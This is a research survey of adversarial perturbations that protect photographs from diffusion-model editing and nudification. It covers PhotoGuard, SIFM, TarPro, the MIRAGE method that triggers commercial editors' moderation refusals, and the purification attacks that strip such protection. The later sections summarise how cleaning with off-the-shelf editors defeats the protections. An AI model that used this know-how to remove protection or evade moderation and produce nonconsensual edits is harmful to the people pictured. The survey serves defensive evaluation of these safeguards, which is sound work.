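In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025), Tang, Ayambem and colleagues tested whether protected photographs made Stable Diffusion 1.5 worse at following instructions. They applied PhotoGuard to Flickr8k, a collection of about 8,000 captioned photographs. For each photograph, a language model wrote one instruction close to the original caption and another far from it. For a caption about a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin, the close instruction might ask for a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house, and the far one for two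 cats on a couch.

The researchers edited the original and the protected photograph with the same five random seeds. They then scored how well each output matched the instruction, using CLIP-S and PAC-S++, two measures built on networks that match pictures with text:

change = (score with protection − score without) / score without

On Flickr8k, protection slightly improved the match on average, for both kinds of instruction and on both measures. Tang and colleagues also had the editor change the style of photographs and artworks. The artworks were protected with Mist and Glaze, two tools for artists. The table gives the share of pictures whose score rose or stayed the same.

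| Protection and task | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, instruction close to the caption | 54% | 62% |
| PhotoGuard, instruction far from the caption | 62% | 68% |
| PhotoGuard, photographs into art styles | 78% | 68% |
| Mist, artworks into another style | 54% | 57% |
| Glaze, artworks into another style | 54% | 57% |

If protection made no difference, about half of the scores would rise by chance. The 54% figures are therefore weak evidence that protection helps the forger, but good evidence that it doesn't stop the editor from following instructions. The effect is much clearer for photographs turned into art.

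Tang and colleagues attribute the improved match with the instruction to how the editor handles noise. The perturbation makes the latent noisier at each step, and the editor replaces noisy areas with new content while leaving clean areas mostly unchanged. Since the text guides the new content, a noisier photograph gives the instruction more influence. To test this, they replaced PhotoGuard's computed pattern with random noise, and the match again improved.

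The same explanation suggests a possible benefit for the person in the photograph. An editor that relies more on the text may rely less on the picture, so the output could follow the instruction perfectly but show someone else. That output would be rated a better edit, because the two scores compare it only with the text. Tang and colleagues show outputs that keep recognisable parts of the original, but they didn't measure how often the person was still identifiable.

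The scores can also be wrong about small edits. In an example from *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the description included a crown, but an unedited portrait scored higher than one to which the editor had added a crown.

### Asking whether the edit failed

Dong and colleagues object even more strongly to comparing pixels. They tested two protections against an editor told to "make her a witch." Compared with the edit of the unprotected image, one protected output had almost five times the squared error of the other, based on peak signal-to-noise ratio, but both showed a witch. The unprotected edit used heavy make-up, while the protected ones added a pointed hat.

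Later results from Gu and colleagues support the objection. On Stable Diffusion 3, Mist moved the outputs much further from the normal edits than PhotoGuard's encoder attack did (about three times the squared error), but it stopped the edit slightly less often (56% of the time against 58%). Gu and colleagues also observe that many earlier protections mainly add texture or shift the colours, leaving the requested edit largely intact. Yeh and colleagues saw a similar effect in their portraits, which had both blond hair and coloured patches.

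Dong and colleagues propose the Immunization Success Rate instead. An edit counts as failed if the output doesn't match the instruction, or if its quality is so poor that it is unacceptable or clearly manipulated. Two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 model evaluate each picture, and the protection counts as successful only if both classify the edit as failed.

Their own method, SIFM, disturbs the features inside the noise-removal network. One part of its loss pushes those features away from their values in a normal edit to change what the picture shows. The other part shrinks the features to lower the picture's quality. The tests used 100 pictures, a perturbation limit of about 8 brightness levels out of 255, and full access to each editor. The first figure in each table cell is for the instruction used to compute the perturbation, and the second is for new instructions.

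| Editor | SIFM | PhotoGuard, encoder attack | EditShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 79%, 65% | 63%, 54% | 50%, 26% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 83%, 68% | 75%, 51% | 48%, 36% |
| HQ-Edit | 97%, 71% | 84%, 62% | 88%, 45% |

The second figures matter more, because a protector can't know what prompt the forger will type. The tables don't include results for unprotected photographs, so they don't show how many edits would have failed without protection.

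Counting poor quality as success brings back much of the problem with distorting attacks on GANs. A nude with green streaks across it can still humiliate someone, although Dong and colleagues reason that a clearly manipulated picture is useless to the forger. An edit that doesn't match the instruction can also do harm, as when the forger asks for a nude of someone on a beach and gets one in a bedroom.

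The published rates don't separate the two kinds of failure. The closest evidence is a test of SIFM's two parts on Stable Diffusion 3. The part meant to spoil quality succeeded 73% of the time alone, the part meant to change the content 66%, and both together 79%. Spoiled pictures may account for many of the successes, although either part could cause either kind of failure. Some successes are ideal for the protector. For example, a forger who asked HQ-Edit to make a woman look like a zombie got a picture of an empty hallway.

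The rate also depends on who judges. In a check on 150 outputs, people agreed with the Gemini models about overall success 74% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (76%). About a quarter of the verdicts are therefore disputable.

SPIN, the newest of these methods, reaches higher rates. It avoids running the whole edit by estimating the finished latent from an early noisy one, which only requires rearranging the formula for adding noise:

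estimated z₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · estimated noise) / √ᾱₜ

It makes this estimate for four random continuations of the same edit and pushes their average away from the normal result. This takes about 16 seconds per picture on Stable Diffusion 3 and makes the perturbation less dependent on one instruction. With new instructions, Gu and colleagues report success rates of 85% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 91% on InstructPix2Pix.

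These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because Gu and colleagues used different pictures and two different judges, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL. In their tests, EditShield succeeded against 79% of new instructions on InstructPix2Pix, compared with 36% in the study by Dong and colleagues. SPIN's lead over its rivals in the same test is better evidence than the rates. As before, the rates are ambiguous because severe degradation counts as success.

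### Blocking only the harmful part

Shen, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *TarPro*, measured harmful content directly. Their perturbation should make an editor ignore the harmful part of an instruction and carry out the rest. If the forger types "make her naked and wear a hat", the output should show a clothed woman in a hat. The protector wants to

minimise M(G(x + η, harmful), G(x, harmless)) + M(G(x + η, harmless), G(x, harmless))

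where M measures the difference between two pictures and "harmless" is the instruction without its harmful part. The first term blocks the harmful content and the second preserves ordinary edits. In practice, Shen and colleagues give the second term a tenth of the weight. The first term works like a nullifying attack, except that it cancels only part of the edit.

They tested the method on computer-generated people, using 100 harmful instructions and a budget of 8 levels. An automated safety checker screened the outputs for nudity, violence and other explicit content, and the table gives the share it flagged.

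| Protection | InstructPix2Pix | MagicBrush | HQ-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 51% | 47% |
| PhotoGuard | 34% | 48% | 85% |
| EditShield | 49% | 24% | 24% |
| Mist | 43% | 48% | 51% |
| AdvDM | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| TarPro | 10% | 9% | 11% |

These results are the clearest evidence so far that disrupting an edit is not the same as preventing harmful content. EditShield changed InstructPix2Pix's outputs more than any other protection in the test, yet left the share of harmful outputs at 49%. PhotoGuard lowered that share on one editor and almost doubled it on another.

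Tang and colleagues' noise explanation could account for PhotoGuard's result on HQ-Edit, since a noisier photograph gives a harmful instruction more influence. Or the checker may have mistaken mangled pictures for gore or nudity. Shen and colleagues also asked 20 academics to choose the result without explicit content, and TarPro got the most votes. The vote supports the ranking but doesn't explain the 85%.

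TarPro's rate of about 10% is a large improvement, but a forger can keep trying new instructions. The protector also needs full access to the editor. Shen and colleagues measured success on the three editors they had full access to, and a perturbation that filters instructions so precisely in one editor may not do so in another.

### Making the editor see a tiger

In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) compute one fixed pattern that can be added to any picture. It is designed to make the editor process the picture as if it showed a chosen target, such as a tiger or the footballer Ronaldo. Because the pattern is already computed, someone who wants to protect a picture can add it without a graphics card.

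The method alters cross-attention, where the editor connects words with parts of the picture. One loss makes the protected photograph's cross-attention for the word "tiger" resemble that of a tiger picture. Another makes its cross-attention for words that describe its real content differ as much as possible from the original's. Lee and colleagues trained the pattern on 10,000 captioned pictures using Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a budget of 10 levels.

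They tested the new pattern on that editor, two other versions of Stable Diffusion and InstructPix2Pix. The main test set had 500 generated pictures of ten kinds of object. They used CLIP to score how similar each edited picture's content was to the original's, with higher scores meaning more similar. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pattern lowered the score from 0.744 to 0.673. PhotoGuard's two attacks lowered it to 0.677 and 0.662, but they used a larger perturbation budget and had to be computed separately for every picture. On InstructPix2Pix, which was not used in training, the new pattern lowered the score from 0.810 to 0.729.

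These scores don't show how often a harmful edit would remain, and Lee and colleagues don't report that rate. In their examples, an edited bus became an unrelated human figure, while a man, a cow and a deer came out much changed but still matched the instruction. If a nudifier's output changed as it did in those last three examples, it would show a naked stranger. That would spare the person in the photograph most of the harm, as a successful defence against face swapping does.

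It would help much less against a nudifier that masks the body, because such a program copies the original face even if the editor misidentifies what the photograph shows.

### Triggering the provider's own refusal

The most widely used editors run on their providers' servers, where the protector can't inspect them. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether protections computed on a downloaded model work on these editors. They used Flux-Klein-4B, a recent open editor, to compute four kinds of perturbation with a budget of 16 levels. They then sent 148 protected pictures to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine.

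The perturbations degraded Flux's own output, but the commercial editors still produced high-quality pictures. An AI judge rated only 2% to 14% of the edits as failures, depending on the protection and the service. The protection may not have caused all of these failures, since commercial editors sometimes ignore part of an instruction anyway. Even BlurGuard and TDAE, which were designed to work across models, did little better than PhotoGuard.

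Nasery and colleagues therefore leave the editor alone and target the moderation system in front of it. Commercial services check each uploaded picture and refuse to edit it if it appears to break their rules. MIRAGE adds a perturbation that makes an innocent photograph look forbidden to that system:

maximise Σᵢ φᵢ(x + η), while changing no pixel value by more than ε

Here φᵢ is the similarity between the photograph and a few examples of prohibited content, as computed by the i-th of eight open models. These models stand in for the hidden moderation systems. Sexually explicit examples worked better than violent ones because the services moderate sexual content more strictly.

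GPT-Image refused to edit 100% of the protected pictures, Gemini 88.5% and Grok 94%. A refusal doesn't depend on the instruction, so the person protecting a picture doesn't have to guess the edit, and the forger gets no damaged picture to share. Nasery and colleagues tested only ordinary edits, such as putting a person in an office. This is a reasonable test, since a service that refuses a harmless edit because of the photograph should also refuse a harmful one.

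The refusals are less reliable when the perturbation is harder to see. With perturbations of up to 8 levels instead of 16, GPT-Image refused about 90% of the photographs of people, while Gemini and Grok refused roughly 70% to 77%. Perturbations of up to 16 levels leave visible artefacts in some pictures.

The researchers also took 48 photographs of people, each protected at 16 levels, and tried to remove the protection before uploading them. The table shows how often each service still refused.

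| Treatment | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression, blur or halving the size | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cropping and sharpening, as for a social media preview | 73% | 77% | 75% |
| Cleaning with a downloaded model | 56% | 65% | 78% |
| Strongest removal attempt | 8% | 11% | 6% |

MIRAGE withstands accidental processing far better than most perturbations against GANs, but a skilled forger can defeat it. However, the strongest removal attempt left so much damage that the AI judge counted almost half of the GPT-Image edits as failures, including refusals.

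Providers can also change their moderation without notice. The refusal rate on Grok fluctuated considerably between early and mid-June 2026. A provider might train its system to ignore such perturbations, since it would see MIRAGE as causing false alarms.

If moderation software classifies a protected portrait as sexually explicit, the social network where its owner wants to post it might block or flag it. Nasery and colleagues didn't test this.

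### One cleaning, many edits

A forger who can't edit a protected photograph directly can first remove the protective perturbation, and recent editing models are very good at this. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six protections, including PhotoGuard, Mist and AdvDM, in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*. They used 2,100 tasks in which Stable Diffusion repainted part of a picture, and computed every perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 16 levels.

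Edits of protected photographs differed from edits of unprotected ones by roughly 40 to 52 brightness levels without cleaning, and by 27 to 34 after cleaning with the best purifier. Compressing an unprotected photograph before editing it also produced a difference of about 20 levels, so some difference is unavoidable. Cleaning one picture took about a minute.

Zhao and colleagues define the forger's success as getting close to the normal edit, which understates the threat because any convincing picture would do. They also used ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences that rates how good a picture looks and how well it fits the instruction. For photographs protected by DiffusionGuard, one of the six protections, cleaning raised the ImageReward score from −0.46 to 0.05. Unprotected photographs that went through two other cleaning methods scored 0.10 and 0.12.

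The purifier works well partly because it uses a different kind of network from the one the protector attacked. When it redraws the photograph, it keeps the scene but removes most of the protective pattern. The forger can then edit the cleaned copy with any editor, as many times as they like.

A forger may not need a special purifier. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary image editors can remove many kinds of protective pattern. Their eight case studies covered six protection schemes, including one against GAN face manipulation. The editors outperformed specialised removal tools in all four case studies that compared them.

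Pleimling and colleagues also found that larger and more advanced editors remove protection more effectively, so protected photographs already online are likely to become easier to clean. The cleaning still worked on two protections that the researchers had tried to make resistant to it.

Lee and colleagues report more encouraging results for their fixed pattern, which remained more disruptive after cleaning than the other universal patterns they tested. But its lead was small in absolute terms. One cleaning method removed more than half of the pattern's effect on content, raising the CLIP similarity between the edit and the original from 0.673 to 0.717, compared with 0.744 for an unprotected photograph.

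### Which forgers can each safeguard reach?

Whether a perturbation or moderation helps depends mainly on where the forger does the editing. A perturbation protects a single photograph wherever it goes, while moderation on a service protects every photograph uploaded there, including old ones that nobody thought to protect.

| Forger's editor | Perturbation that disrupts the edit | MIRAGE | Moderation by the service |
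|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial service | Rarely works | Usually causes a refusal, unless the forger removes it | Covers all photographs, if it recognises the request |
| Nudify website with its own model | Depends on how similar the model is to the protector's | No effect if the site doesn't moderate | Only if the operator wants it |
| Downloaded model | Works best if the protector had the same model | No effect | None that the forger can't switch off |

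For the large services, moderation is a more practical safeguard than adversarial attacks. The provider can examine the instruction, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture, whereas someone who adds an attack to a photograph controls only the photograph. The provider can also update its checks after a failure, and people don't have to know about the risk or alter their pictures.

MIRAGE requires the provider to set suitable rules and enforce them. Grok's provider already had a usage policy when Grok produced sexualised images in January 2026. MIRAGE could still help in such a case, because a service that accepts a harmful instruction might reject the photograph. But the picture check would have to work after the instruction check had failed, and a provider that loosens one may well loosen the other.

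Neither kind of safeguard offers much protection against a nudify website. Its operator profits from the pictures that moderation would block, so the site has no refusal for MIRAGE to trigger. A disruptive perturbation might work if the site runs a model closely related to the one the protector used. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, perturbations made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 disrupted version 2.0 almost as much. SIFM's perturbations also carried over between InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 3, but with lower success rates of 49% and 62%. An operator who switches to a very different model, or cleans every upload automatically, would avoid most of this disruption.

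When a forger runs a downloaded model at home, no provider can see or moderate the requests, and the forger can retry without paying for each attempt. The perturbation is then the only defense, and it works best against the model for which the protector computed it.

Nasery and colleagues tried to protect photographs from both commercial services and downloaded models by combining MIRAGE with PhotoGuard in one perturbation. In their examples, the commercial services refused the photograph and Flux produced a degraded edit. They describe the results as preliminary and show only example pictures, without success rates. The protector also has to know which downloaded model the forger will use, and that model still produces a damaged picture instead of refusing.
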